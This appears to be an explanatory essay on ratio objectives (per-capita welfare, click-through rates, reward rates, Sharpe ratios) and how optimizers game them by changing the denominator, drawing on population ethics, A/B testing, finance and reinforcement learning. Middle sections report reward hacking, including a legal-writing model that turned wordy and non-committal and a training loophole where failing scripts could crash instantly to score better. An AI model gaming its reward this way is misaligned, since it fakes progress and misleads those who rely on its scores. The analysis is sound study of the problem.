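# How per-capita and ratio objectives fail when optimizers can change the denominator

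## What a ratio objective is and how changing the denominator moves it

A ratio objective is a goal of the form numerator divided by denominator. Averages, rates and per-capita figures all have this form, such as welfare per person, profit per share, reward per hour or errors per user. The numerator adds up something that somebody wants more or less of, and the denominator counts units, such as people, shares or hours. An optimizer is anything that selects actions because they improve a score, whether it is a health minister, a company or a learning algorithm. If an optimizer can change the denominator, it can improve the score without benefiting anyone.

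The standard example in ethics is average welfare. The online introduction *Population Ethics* defines average utilitarianism as the view that one outcome is better than another if and only if its average well-being is higher. The numerator is the sum of everyone's well-being, the unit is a person, and the optimizer is anyone who chooses policies by that standard. A familiar example in business is the click-through rate, which is the number of clicks on a link divided by the number of times a page displayed it. The unit is a display, and the optimizer is the product team that keeps whichever design scores higher.

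In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by acting on an environment and receiving a numerical reward for what it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) defines the policy as the rule that picks the agent's next action, and the agent's goal as the largest expected sum of rewards. That sum is the return, and one run from a starting state to an end is an episode. A thesis, *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), lists three main objectives, which are the total return, a discounted return in which later rewards count for less, and the average reward. The average reward is the sum of rewards over H steps divided by H, as H grows without limit. It is the only ratio objective of the three, and it is fairly safe because every step adds exactly one to H whatever the agent does. The agent can change the denominator when actions take different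 lengths of time, or when the score is divided by something the agent produces, such as words written or questions attempted.

People use ratios mostly to compare groups of different sizes. Oregon State University's *Measures of Disease Frequency*, a textbook chapter, compares 1,000 cases of flu in Ashland, New Hampshire, with 100,000 in New York City. The raw counts are nearly useless for this comparison because Ashland has roughly two thousand residents and New York has more than eight million, so about half of Ashland is sick but only about 1% of New York. *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a catalogue of mistakes that Microsoft teams made in interpreting their own experiments, adds a statistical reason. A user's click-through rate lies between 0 and 1, whereas the number of clicks has no upper limit, so the rate varies less and an experiment usually detects a change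 in it more easily.

### The marginal rule

Take N units with average a, so that their total is Na. Add one more unit worth w. The new average is (Na + w)/(N + 1), and subtracting the old average leaves

(Na + w)/(N + 1) − a = (w − a)/(N + 1).

Removing a unit worth w instead gives

(Na − w)/(N − 1) − a = (a − w)/(N − 1).

Both denominators are positive as long as somebody remains, so the direction of the change depends only on whether w lies above or below a. This is the marginal rule: adding a unit raises an average only if the unit's own contribution exceeds the current average, and removing one raises it only if the contribution falls short. Whether w is good or bad in itself plays no part. The current average works as a price of admission, and the price shifts whenever the membership does. (Where a low score is the good one, as with errors per user, the inequalities stay the same and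 the incentives turn round.)

Adding or removing people can move average and total welfare in opposite directions. Suppose four people have welfare 9, 8, 7 and 4, so the total is 28 and the average is 7. Removing the person at 4 raises the average by (7 − 4)/3 = 1, to 8, but lowers the total to 24. Adding a fifth person at 6 to the original four lowers the average by (7 − 6)/5 = 0.2, to 6.8, but raises the total to 34.

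The process continues after the first removal. Once the person at 4 is gone, the average is 8, so removing the person at 7 raises it to 8.5. The person at 8 is then below average. Any group whose members differ has someone below its average, so an optimizer that can remove anyone ends with a single person at 9 and a total of 9.

Writers on population ethics usually put zero at a neutral life, one neither good nor bad for the person who lives it. A life above zero is worth living and one below zero is worse than no life, so everyone in the example, including the fifth person, has a life worth living. Moving zero does not change how averages rank outcomes, because it shifts every average by the same amount, but it can change how totals rank them. If zero moves up by 5, the four people are at 4, 3, 2 and −1, for a total of 8. Removing the last person then raises the total to 9, whereas on the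 old scale it lowered the total.

Some ratios are even more exposed to changes in the denominator. The epidemiology text *Measures of Risk* points out that the numerator and denominator may be entirely different things, such as the number of hospitals and residents in a city. A new resident brings no hospital, so w is zero, and the score falls with every arrival and rises with every departure.

### Four ways to move a denominator

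A change can remove items from the denominator without anyone intending it. Microsoft once ran an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two versions of a product, in which the new version opened links on the MSN homepage in a new browser tab. Dmitriev and colleagues report that the homepage's average loading time rose by 8.32 per cent, while the number of homepage loads fell by 7.8 per cent. In the old version, people pressed the back button to return to the homepage, and those reloads were quick because the browser had kept a copy. With the new tab, nobody needed to go back, so these fast loads dropped out of the average and it rose.

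A team whose bonus depends on loading time could also use this mechanism in the other direction, adding easy units by nudging visitors to reload a page that their browsers already hold. An optimizer scored on an average has reason to add anything that scores better than the current average, however trivial, and to refuse anything that scores worse, however useful. *Ratio metrics* (2014), a blog post from an engineer at Spotify, rejects average session length as a metric because adding a few short sessions to the existing ones lowers the average, even though nobody has listened any less.

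Another MSN test shows how such a refusal can lose revenue. The team moved a module of links from near the bottom of the main page to a higher position. Displays of the module rose by 200 per cent and clicks on it by 74 per cent, and its click-through rate fell by 40 per cent. For every 100 old displays there were 200 new ones, which added 74 per cent as many clicks as the old ones had earned. A new display therefore earned clicks at about 37 per cent of the old rate, so by the marginal rule the new displays lowered the average even though they added clicks. Revenue rose because the promoted module made more money than the modules that lost clicks, and Dmitriev and colleagues count the change as a success.

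Reclassification moves a unit from one denominator to another, which can raise both groups' averages without changing any unit's value. For example, the groups {4, 8, 9} and {1, 2, 3} have averages of 7 and 2. Moving the 4 to the second group produces {8, 9}, with an average of 8.5, and {1, 2, 3, 4}, with an average of 2.5. The average of all six numbers stays at 4.5. Both averages rise whenever the unit that leaves the higher-average group lies between the two original averages. Physicians call this the Will Rogers phenomenon, a name that *The Will Rogers phenomenon, breast cancer and race* traces to Alvan Feinstein and to a joke about migrants who left Oklahoma for California and raised the average intelligence of both states.

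The same effect occurs in medicine. *What Does Standard 5.8 Measure?* examines a standard that holds lung cancer surgeons accountable for how thoroughly they check lymph nodes. A more thorough check finds hidden spread in patients who would otherwise have been classed as node-negative. These patients were the worst cases in the node-negative group but are the best cases in the node-positive group, so moving them raises the survival rate in both groups without benefiting any patient. The survival rate for all patients together is unaffected because nobody leaves that denominator.

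Accounting choices can also change the denominator. A project with benefits of 10 and costs of 5 has a benefit-cost ratio of 2. Counting 3 of the costs as a deduction from benefits raises the ratio to 7/2, or 3.5, but the net benefit is still 5. The US Department of Transportation guidance *Regulatory Impact Analysis* tells agencies to emphasise net benefits over ratios, and quotes a federal circular's warning that ratios alone can mislead.

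The remaining method is to change how long an activity lasts. Suppose a task yields 10 in its first hour and 2 in its second. Someone who stops after an hour gets 10 per hour, while someone who finishes gets 12 in total but only 6 per hour. The units here are hours, and the second is below average. Whether stopping early is a real improvement or only raises the ratio depends on what the person can do with the free hour. When the numerator counts something bad, the optimizer instead has an incentive to add time. For example, an idle hour at the end of a shift lowers the number of errors per hour without correcting any errors.

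### Two kinds of average, and division by zero

"Clicks per display" is ambiguous once there are several users. One can add up everybody's clicks and divide by everybody's displays, which gives a ratio of sums. Or one can work out each user's rate and average the rates, which gives a mean of ratios. With Xᵢ clicks and nᵢ displays for user i, and N users, the two are

ΣXᵢ / Σnᵢ and (1/N) Σ(Xᵢ / nᵢ).

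If a light user sees 2 displays and clicks once, and a heavy user sees 100 and clicks 10 times, the ratio of sums is 11/102, or about 11 per cent. The mean of ratios is the average of 50 and 10 per cent, which is 30 per cent. If the light user clicks both times after a redesign and the heavy user clicks only 5 times, the ratio of sums falls to about 7 per cent while the mean of ratios rises to 52.5 per cent. Such reversals also happen in practice. *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing* (2019) cites a report from the search company Yandex that the two measures can move in different directions. They do so because they weight users differently. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that a ratio of sums is itself an average of individual ratios, with more weight on the more active users.

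Dmitriev and colleagues prefer the mean of ratios, partly because its outer denominator is the number of users, which the experimenters control. But the inner denominators can still change. The MSN module's click-through rate, calculated as a mean of ratios, fell by 40 per cent because the number of displays per user changed.

A user who saw no displays has a rate of 0/0, which is undefined. An analyst who wants a mean of ratios must leave that user out, so the number of users counted depends on what the product showed them. The average of an empty group is also undefined, not zero, so the removal formula, which divides by N − 1, fails when the last unit is removed. Somebody has to choose a score for empty groups, and an optimizer will act on that choice. If the score is zero, an optimizer can raise the score of any group with a negative average by removing all its members.

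### Measuring with a ratio and maximising it

Ratios can still be good measures. When the number of people is fixed, average and total welfare rank every outcome identically, so a statistician can report either. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction* distinguishes ratios whose denominator the experiment can change from those whose denominator stays stable, and urges caution in assuming stability. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend printing the numerator and denominator beside every ratio. Analysts who did so could see why the MSN module's rate had fallen and keep the new layout. An optimizer whose only goal was that rate would have moved the module back to the bottom of the page.

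The general principle is Goodhart's law, which *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives in its popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The researchers tested it on small artificial decision problems, each with a true reward and a series of proxies that resembled it more or less closely. They optimised each proxy increasingly hard, and in 19.3 per cent of cases the true reward rose and then fell. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy ungameable if raising its expected return can never lower the true one. They prove that over the full range of policies, including randomised ones, this holds only in the trivial case where one of the two rewards is constant.

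Machine-learning researchers call this failure reward hacking, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes as a system raising its measured reward while bypassing or damaging the intended goal. This doesn't require malice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that a finite evaluation leaves out some dimensions of quality, and that this alone can explain their neglect. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model was trained on surface features of legal writing, with no penalty for declining to commit itself. Its proxy score rose without any gain in accuracy, and its writing became wordier, with more citations, and always non-committal.

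How much harm follows depends on where the optimizer starts and how far it can go. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a world whose value is happiness plus beauty, with limited resources for both, and an optimizer that maximizes only happiness. The world ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, which is a loss if it began with 3 of each (a total of 6) and a small gain if it began with 2 of each (a total of 4). An average leaves out the size of the group, but this omission does no harm if the optimizer cannot change the size.

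Where the optimizer can change the denominator, there are five positions on what to maximise. Defenders of a rate keep the ratio when the denominator is something scarce, such as time, because an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Average utilitarians also keep it when the denominator is people, and judge outcomes by average welfare. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum instead, so losing the person at 4 makes things worse and gaining the person at 6 makes them better. A fourth group starts from the total but subtracts a fixed amount for each unit, set in advance. In population ethics this amount is called the critical level, and adding a life is an improvement only if its welfare exceeds that level. Others keep the average but divide by a count that is set before the optimizer acts or kept out of its reach. Removing the person at 4 then leaves a total of 24, still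 divided by four, and the score drops from 7 to 6.

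## The case for maximising a rate when the denominator is scarce

Suppose job A pays $10 and takes 2 hours, while job B pays $24 and takes 6. A pays $5 an hour and B pays $4. A worker who has 12 hours and can repeat either job earns $60 by doing A six times or $48 by doing B twice. A's smaller payment doesn't matter because the worker can use the time saved to do A again. Now suppose the worker can take only one job, once, and has no use for the spare time. B is then better by $14, so choosing the job with the higher hourly rate would be a mistake.

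Defenders of rates argue that when time or money is limited and anything saved can go to another use, an optimizer that cuts the denominator makes a real improvement. *Optimal Nudging* (Uribe Muriel, Lozano and Anderson, 2015) illustrates this with a game in which a player gains $1 for a win and loses $1 for a loss. A cautious strategy always wins but takes 100 moves, while a hasty one wins 60 per cent of the time and takes 10 moves on average. For a single game the cautious strategy is better, with an expected gain of $1 against 20 cents. Over 1,000 moves, however, the cautious player wins 10 games and gains $10, while the hasty player wins about 60 games, loses about 40 and gains about $20.

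### Dinkelbach's theorem

The two situations differ in what an hour is worth, and a theorem from the 1960s makes the difference exact. For a numerator N and a denominator D that is always positive, the best attainable ratio N/D equals p if and only if the largest attainable value of N − pD is zero. In *Algorithms for Quadratic Fractional Programming Problems* (1976), Ibaraki, Ishii and colleagues credit this result to Jagannathan and Dinkelbach. Dinkelbach gave a simpler proof of Jagannathan's theorem in *On Nonlinear Fractional Programming* (1967) and built an algorithm on it.

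If p is the best ratio, then N/D is at most p for every option, so N − pD is at most zero, and it equals zero exactly when the ratio is p. The options that maximise the ratio are therefore the same options that maximise N − pD.

To use the theorem directly, one would have to know the best ratio already. Dinkelbach's algorithm gets round this by starting with a guess for p, finding the option with the highest N − pD, and taking that option's own ratio as the next p. For the two jobs, starting from zero, it goes like this:

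| p | A: 10 − 2p | B: 24 − 6p | Better job | Its hourly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 24 | B | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | A | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | −6 | A | 5 |

At p = 5 the highest score is zero, so 5 is the best rate and the process stops. Larger problems need more rounds, but Schaible (1976) showed in *Fractional Programming. II, On Dinkelbach's Algorithm* that convergence is faster than linear, meaning the error shrinks by a larger factor each round.

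A ratio optimizer thus behaves as if each unit of the denominator were worth p. In the first row of the table, the worker has no use for spare time, so an hour is worth nothing and the worker rightly takes B. The two jobs tie when an hour is worth 3.5, because B takes four more hours and brings in 14 more. The choice therefore depends on whether the worker can earn more than 3.5 an hour elsewhere.

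The price depends on everything else the optimizer could do. If a third job appears that pays 8 for one hour's work, the best rate rises to 8 and A's score falls from 0 to −6, although nothing about A has changed. This is the marginal rule again, with the best attainable average as the price of admission. (A charge fixed in advance would have stayed where it was.)

### How long to stay at a bush

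The ecologist Eric Charnov reached the same rule in 1976 by asking how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on. His marginal value theorem applies when food comes in patches and each patch yields less as the animal depletes it. The animal's long-run rate of finding food is highest if it leaves each patch when the rate there falls to the average for the whole habitat, including time spent travelling between patches.

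Suppose a bush yields 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next bush is 2 minutes away. A bird that leaves after three minutes gets 24 berries every 5 minutes, or 4.8 a minute. Leaving after two minutes gives 4.5 and leaving after four gives about 4.7. The fourth minute isn't worth staying for because it brings only 4 berries, less than the bird averages by moving on. If the next bush is 7 minutes away, each minute is worth less, because the best average is only about 2.5 berries a minute, and the bird should stay at the same bush for the fourth minute.

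By the same reasoning, someone who quits the two-hour task from the previous section after one hour gains only if the free hour is worth more than the 2 they would have earned by spending it on the task.

In *Optimal foraging*, Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov (1977) reviewed early tests of how well animals follow such rules and concluded that the data supported the simple models reasonably well. But they expected the models to need a lot of modification, especially where animals pursue something more complicated than energy. For example, a bird that must also watch for hawks may do badly by maximising berries per minute.

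### Actions that take different lengths of time

Reinforcement learning usually counts every action as one step. In a semi-Markov decision process, each action brings a reward r and also takes its own length of time δ, and the next state and the time taken depend on the current state and the action. Uribe Muriel and colleagues note that δ can equally stand for energy or money. The agent's goal is the reward rate, which over n actions, as n grows without limit, is

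ρ = E[r₁ + … + rₙ] / E[δ₁ + … + δₙ],

where E stands for the expected value. This is a ratio of sums, and with a limited supply of time it has to be. An agent that earns 10 in one hour and then 9 in nine hours has made 19 in 10 hours, a rate of 1.9. The mean of its two hourly rates is 5.5, but no budget of hours would ever pay out at that rate.

The policy with the best rate does not always have the highest reward or the lowest cost. Discounting later rewards, a common way to make an agent hurry, does not reliably find that policy. Uribe Muriel and colleagues instead fix p for a while, search for the policy with the highest resulting total, and then adjust p. Any standard learning method can perform the search.

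Always taking the action with the best ratio can also lower the overall rate. In one situation in a test problem from *Reward-Rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026), the agent chooses between a slow action that brings a reward of 1.8 in 2 units of time and a fast one that brings 1 in 1 unit. The fast action has the better ratio, 1 against 0.9. But the slow action brings an extra 0.8 for its extra unit of time, so it is the right choice whenever the agent's best overall rate is below 0.8, as it was throughout the paper's simulations.

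### Charging a language model for its time

Tian and Yang's main experiments apply the idea to Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model that they trained to write machine-learning programs. Each action is a script that runs for δ seconds and earns a score r for the quality of its results. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards r alone, but their method, Reward-rate Policy Gradient, uses the relative reward r − pδ, where p is an estimate of the attainable score per second.

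Estimating p is difficult because nobody knows the best rate before finding the best policy. One earlier method compared every possible policy, which is infeasible for a language model. Another ran the current policy repeatedly before each update, which is slow when a single run can take minutes. Tian and Yang estimate p from past attempts. At each step they fit a statistical model to the rewards and times so far, giving older data less weight. They then draw 1,000 plausible rates from the model and use the 95th percentile as their estimate.

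They prove, for a simplified problem, that the right choice of p reproduces Dinkelbach's iteration. If each new p equals the true rate of the policy that looks best at the old p, the process reaches the best rate in finitely many steps. The guarantee is much weaker when the estimate is imperfect. If the estimate can be off by a factor of 1 + γ, p ends up between 1 − Rγ/(1 + γ) and 1 + γ times the best rate, where R is the longest possible duration divided by the shortest. Most scripts in the main experiment could run for 0.1 to 600 seconds, which would make R 6,000. The lower limit is then negative, and so useless, unless the estimate is accurate to within about 0.02 per cent, so the case for the method has to rest on how it performs.

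The first test used 22 tasks from MLE-Bench, a benchmark based on data-science competitions. The baseline was the same model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, with time limited only by a cut-off, usually ten minutes per script. Both versions could revise their earlier scripts. After the same total running time, the model trained on relative reward scored 19.2 per cent better on average across 20 tasks, after Tian and Yang dropped the largest and smallest improvements. In one task, identifying who wrote horror stories, the baseline's script trained a large set of decision trees in 13 seconds and had an error of 0.727. The other model's script used a much simpler classifier, which took 5 seconds and had an error of 0.469. The results support the claim that including time in the reward helps when time is short, but the baseline was easy to beat because its reward did not favour faster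 scripts within the cut-off.

The second test was the NanoGPT speedrun, where the aim is to train a small language model on eight graphics processors until its prediction error, or loss, falls to 3.28, as quickly as possible. This time the baseline's reward already depended on the time taken to reach the target, with a bonus for going below it. Qwen proposed changes to the training program, and a stronger model, GPT 5.6 Terra, turned them into code. At the end of the time budget, the system trained on relative reward was below 3.28 by a margin 85.7 per cent larger than the baseline's. The two losses probably differed by only a few hundredths, since both systems earned extra credit only down to 3.25. The result is promising, but it comes from just two repetitions of ten training steps each.

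Deducting p for each unit of time also created a loophole. A script that crashes earns no score, so before any penalty its relative reward is −pδ, which is closest to zero if it crashes immediately. By Dinkelbach's theorem, the best policy's relative reward averages exactly zero when p is right. If p is a little too high, even the best policy averages below zero, and an immediate crash can beat it. In the jobs example, a worker charged 5.5 an hour scores −1 for doing A but only about −0.09 for leaving after a minute.

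Tian and Yang closed the loophole by setting the denominator for every failed script to the full time limit, however long it actually ran, and subtracting a further 10. They also counted every run as at least 0.1 seconds long, so that no script could get an enormous rate by finishing almost instantly. In the NanoGPT runs, they left the bonuses for reaching the target out of the estimate of p, since a bonus could otherwise have raised the penalty for every second.

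### Risk as the denominator

Investors often use the Sharpe ratio, whose denominator is risk. It is an investment's average return above that of a safe asset, divided by the standard deviation of its returns, which measures how widely they vary. Suppose fund X returns 6 per cent above the safe rate with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and fund Y returns 12 per cent above it with a standard deviation of 30 per cent. Their Sharpe ratios are 0.6 and 0.4. An investor willing to bear a standard deviation of 15 per cent can borrow at the safe rate and put one and a half times their money into X, for a return 9 per cent above the safe rate. Putting half the money into Y and the rest into the safe asset carries the same risk but returns only 6 per cent above the safe rate. Borrowing plays the same role here as repeating the job did for the worker. An investor who can't borrow, and who doesn't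 mind a standard deviation of 30 per cent, is better off with Y.

Dinkelbach's method also works for the Sharpe ratio. In *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, Ma, Liu and Xia (2025) convert the ratio into an objective that rewards return and penalises variance, the square of the standard deviation. They solve that problem, use the resulting Sharpe ratio to update the penalty, and repeat. They prove that the ratio rises each round and converges to the best attainable value.

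But standard deviation is a poor measure of what investors fear, because it counts unusually good returns as risk. If a fund returns 10, 10 and 40 per cent over three years and the safe rate is zero, the average is 20, the standard deviation is about 14.1 and the ratio is about 1.4. If the manager throws away most of the last year's gain, leaving 10, 10 and 16, the average falls to 12 and the standard deviation to about 2.8. The ratio triples to about 4.2, even though the investor is worse off in one year and no better off in the others.

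In *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002) imagine analysts who can tell in advance which firms will outperform others in the same industry. Using American stock data from 1981 to 1999, they calculate that a fund with such an analyst in every industry would never have had a losing year. Its Sharpe ratio would still have been only 4.26, because the size of its gains varied from year to year and the ratio penalises that variation.

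Managers without any foresight can raise their Sharpe ratio by selling options. In one of the paper's examples, a stock index has a Sharpe ratio of 0.631 over a year. A manager who holds the index can raise this to 0.731 by selling call options, which give the buyer any gains above a set price in return for a fee. Selling put options as well, which oblige the manager to cover losses below a set price, raises it to 0.743. The maximum for any strategy built on the index is 0.748. The manager has given up the largest gains and taken on extra losses in the worst outcomes, so investors receive steady, modest profits with an occasional large loss.

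A short record may contain no crash. Goetzmann and colleagues describe a hedge fund that boasted of the highest Sharpe ratio in its industry and appears to have relied partly on selling puts. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in it. A manager whose returns so far have averaged less than the safe rate can also manipulate the ratio by borrowing heavily for the remaining period, which raises the expected ratio for the whole record.

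In *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007), Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch found that such gaming can substantially distort popular measures even when trading is expensive. They also worked out the conditions under which a measure can resist it. Their measure resembles an average, over the periods in the record, of a power utility such as −1/wealth, which gives each extra unit of wealth less weight than the one before. If each year starts with wealth of 1, the returns of 10, 10 and 40 per cent average −0.844, and the trimmed returns of 10, 10 and 16 average −0.893, so throwing money away lowers the score. The measure is still an average, but the manager can't change the number of periods because the calendar sets it.

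Such a function also gives large losses extra weight, which matters because manipulation usually involves risks that variance does not capture. *Manipulation-Proof Performance Measure and the Cost of Tail Risk* reports that the measure penalises the risk of rare, severe losses. But an average over past returns cannot penalise a crash that hasn't happened yet, so a lucky seller of puts may still look skilled for some years.

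Even a Sharpe ratio that no one has manipulated can mislead if it covers the wrong period. *Implications of Sharpe Ratio as a Performance Measure in Multi-Period Settings* (Cvitanić, Lazrak and Wang, 2007) models managers whose pay depends on the ratio over a short horizon while their investors care about a longer one. In the model, the investors' long-run performance suffered significantly, even when their horizon was not much longer than the managers'. The loss was greater when expected returns tended to revert to their average.

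### When a rate is the right goal

Dinkelbach's theorem shows how to maximise a ratio with any positive denominator, but not why one should. The reason has to be that the denominator is scarce, meaning that something outside the optimizer limits its total supply and whatever one activity frees can be used elsewhere at about the rate p. Displays of the MSN links module did not meet this condition, because there was no fixed stock of them and so no reason to require each new one to match the old click rate. It is unclear whether dividing a language model's reward by the length of its response meets the condition, since a word saved may have no other use.

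The supply must also be large compared with any single action. Suppose job D pays 27 for 5 hours, or 5.4 an hour, against A's 5. In a 6-hour day, D earns 27 and leaves an hour too short for another job, while three rounds of A earn 30. Over a long enough period, any leftover time is a small share of the total, and D earns more.

A worker who keeps their own timesheet can double their hourly rate by recording half the hours. A worker who finishes a two-hour job in one hour by leaving faults for somebody else to repair also doubles their rate. Accurate timekeeping won't reveal this problem because the numerator leaves out the faults, so the repair time has to count against the original job.

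Even when the accounts are honest, the argument works only if the units in the denominator matter solely for what they can produce. An hour withdrawn from job B can still be spent on job A, and an hour has no interests of its own. Average utilitarians put people in the denominator, but people do have interests, and a person removed from a population does not become available for a better life elsewhere.

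## The case for average welfare and the objections about killing and birth

Average utilitarians can't justify dividing by the number of people on the grounds that people are a scarce resource, so they need another reason. They usually argue that welfare matters because it is good for somebody, so how well people's lives go is important, but a larger number of lives isn't a further good. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, adds that a total conceals how a population is doing. A huge total may come from people who are flourishing or from an enormous number whose lives are barely worth living, whereas a very high average normally means that many people have very good lives.

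Pressman (2015), in *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism*, acknowledges a near consensus that average utilitarianism is absurd but argues that it is the theory of population ethics to endorse. He observes that every theory in the field seems to have unpalatable implications. If so, an objection to average utilitarianism has force only if some rival theory avoids it without implying something as bad.

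### An equal chance of being anyone

The economist John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for averages in the 1950s. He imagined an observer who compares societies from self-interest but has "an equal probability of being put in the place of any individual", a phrase quoted in *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*. A rational observer maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible position's utility multiplied by its probability. In a society of N people, every position has probability 1/N, so the expected utility is (u₁ + … + u_N)/N, the average.

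This observer would rather belong to the group with welfare levels of 9, 8, 7 and 4 than to the same group with a fifth person at 6. But that preference assumes the observer is certain to exist. Suppose instead there are ten possible people, the observer is equally likely to be any of them, and never existing counts as zero. The group of four is then worth 28/10, or 2.8, and the group of five 34/10, or 3.4. The denominator is ten in both cases, so this observer ranks societies by their total welfare.

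In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) objects that an observer who assumes he will exist isn't impartial. Someone who knows he will be a man runs no risk in choosing a principle that harms women. In the same way, an observer who is sure to exist runs no risk in choosing a principle that reduces the number of people. Parfit doesn't think the ten-person version is any better, because nobody can seriously suppose that they might turn out never to have existed. He concludes that this method can't settle how many people there should be.

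Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, replies that the comparison with women fails because women have interests that a biased principle would damage, while there are no non-existent people whose interests the observer could neglect. This answers Parfit only if existing can't be better for someone than never existing, which some philosophers dispute. Nebel doubts that the thought experiment can persuade anyone who doesn't already lean towards averages. He thinks it shows that a view can be impartial between people without valuing any good that isn't somebody's.

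Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, uses a similar device, in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. He compares the classical principle, which maximises total happiness, with the average principle. People choosing for their own sake have no reason to accept worse prospects so that the population can be larger. Sikora (1975), in *Utilitarianism*, lists Rawls among those who thought the average principle superior, but Rawls did not adopt it and defended two principles of justice instead. One difficulty he raised is that people who know nothing about their place in society have no grounds for treating every place as equally likely.

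Rawls also objected that total utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons by adding up different people's welfare as if it belonged to one person. Nebel agrees and thinks average utilitarians avoid this mistake. It is hard to see how they avoid it when the number of people is fixed, because average utilitarianism then permits the same sacrifices as total utilitarianism. The two views differ only over whether an additional person's welfare can make up for a loss to somebody else.

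The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected to a different step. *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves, 2017) recounts their argument that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorems represent preferences between gambles and need not measure well-being. For example, a cautious observer's utility might be the square root of welfare. If half of one society has welfare 100 and the other half has 0, its average welfare is 50 but its average utility is 5. The observer would prefer a society in which everyone has welfare 36, because its average utility is 6. This objection changes what goes into the numerator, but the observer still divides by the number of people.

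### A gamble that is better for everyone it affects

A further problem arises when the number of people is uncertain. In *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected*, Gustafsson and Spears (2023) compare two plans, here called P and Q, whose results depend on which of two equally likely states of the world is actual. Bob exists in both states, and Ann exists only in the first.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected average |
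|---|---|---|---|
| Plan P | Ann 1, Bob 1 (average 1) | Bob 7 (average 7) | 4 |
| Plan Q | Ann 1, Bob 9 (average 5) | Bob 1 (average 1) | 3 |

Ann's situation is the same under both plans. Bob has an even chance of 7 or 1 under P and an even chance of 9 or 1 under Q, so Q is better for him whatever his attitude to risk. Yet P has the higher expected average. This would still be true if Q also raised Ann's welfare in State 1 from 1 to 2.

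This happens because the average gives Bob's welfare less weight when Ann is there. In State 1, choosing Q raises his welfare by 8, which raises the average of two people by 4. In State 2, it lowers his welfare by 6, and because he is the only person, the average falls by the full 6. Each state contains the same people under both plans, so the choice of plan doesn't change the denominator. A ratio whose denominator varies by chance can therefore mislead an optimizer even when the optimizer has no influence over that denominator.

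Harsanyi's observer makes the same choice. The observer is certain to exist and has an equal chance of being anyone in whichever state is actual. The observer's probability of being Bob in State 1 is 1/4, and of being Bob in State 2 is 1/2, but Bob knows who he is and gives both states equal weight.

Average utilitarians can reply by averaging in a different order. They can first calculate each possible person's expected welfare if that person exists, and then average those expectations. Under P, Ann expects 1 and Bob expects 4, for an average of 2.5. Under Q, they expect 1 and 5, for an average of 3, so Q ranks higher. Harsanyi seems to have defended this version in correspondence with the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, although it conflicts with his earlier work.

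But this version can choose a plan whose average is certain to be lower. Gustafsson and Spears imagine two plans. In the first, Ann and Bob each get 5 in State 1, and only Bob exists in State 2, at 1. In the second, only Ann exists in State 1, at 6, and both get 2 in State 2. The second plan has the higher average in each state, 6 against 5 and 2 against 1. But this version chooses the first, because Ann expects 5 and Bob expects 3 under it, an average of 4, while under the second they expect 4 and 2, an average of 3.

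Several compromises between average and total welfare share the original problem, but total utilitarianism does not. Its expected totals for P and Q are 4.5 and 5.5. The objection therefore puts average utilitarianism at a disadvantage to its main rival, even by the lenient standard that an objection counts only if other theories do better.

### Killing people who are less happy than average

Critics infer that average utilitarians must approve of killing anyone of below-average happiness, since removing people can raise an average. Wolff notes that switching from the mean to the median wouldn't help, since eliminating people at the bottom raises the median too. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, names seven writers who made this objection, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, and points out that "average utilitarianism" is several theories, only some of which have this implication.

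The theories differ because happiness varies across both people and times. A total utilitarian gets the same answer whether they add up the happiness in each life and then sum over lives, or add up everyone's happiness at each moment and then sum over moments. When one of these steps is an average, the order matters. Hurka's A1 adds up the happiness in each life and then averages over all the lives in history. His A2 averages over the people alive at each moment and then adds up the moments.

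Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year, on a scale where the happiest person today has 10. One person enjoys only 900. Suppose there are ten people, all aged 40, who will live to 80 unless killed and have the same happiness every year. Under A2, the average for each future year is 990 if the tenth person lives and 1,000 if they are killed. Over 40 years, these averages add up to 39,600 if the person lives and 40,000 if they are killed, so killing an extremely happy person counts as an improvement.

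Nine people have lifetime totals of 80,000 and the tenth has 72,000, so the average on A1 is 79,200. Killing the tenth person at 40 cuts their total to 36,000 and the average to 75,600. The denominator remains ten because the victim still lived. A1 and total utilitarianism always agree about a killing that doesn't affect who is born later, since the number of lives is the same either way.

Parfit gives the same answer to the charge. He calls it absurd to average only over the people alive after an action, and thinks the principle should cover everyone who ever lives. Grill adds an independent reason to count whole lives, since some parts of a good life, such as a friendship or an accomplishment, are hard to assign to particular moments. A1 does favour an early death for someone whose remaining years would contain more misery than happiness. Grill finds this intuitive, and notes that it doesn't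 mean anyone should cause the death.

A1 still allows an optimizer to change the denominator through births. In another of Hurka's examples, past lives have contained 100,000 units of happiness on average, but winter has disappeared, so future lives will contain only 90,000. Today's best life contains about 1,000 on this scale. Every new life would lower the average, so on A1 people should stop having children and let humanity die out. A2 avoids this result because it adds a positive amount for every future moment when happy people are alive and, by convention, nothing for an empty moment.

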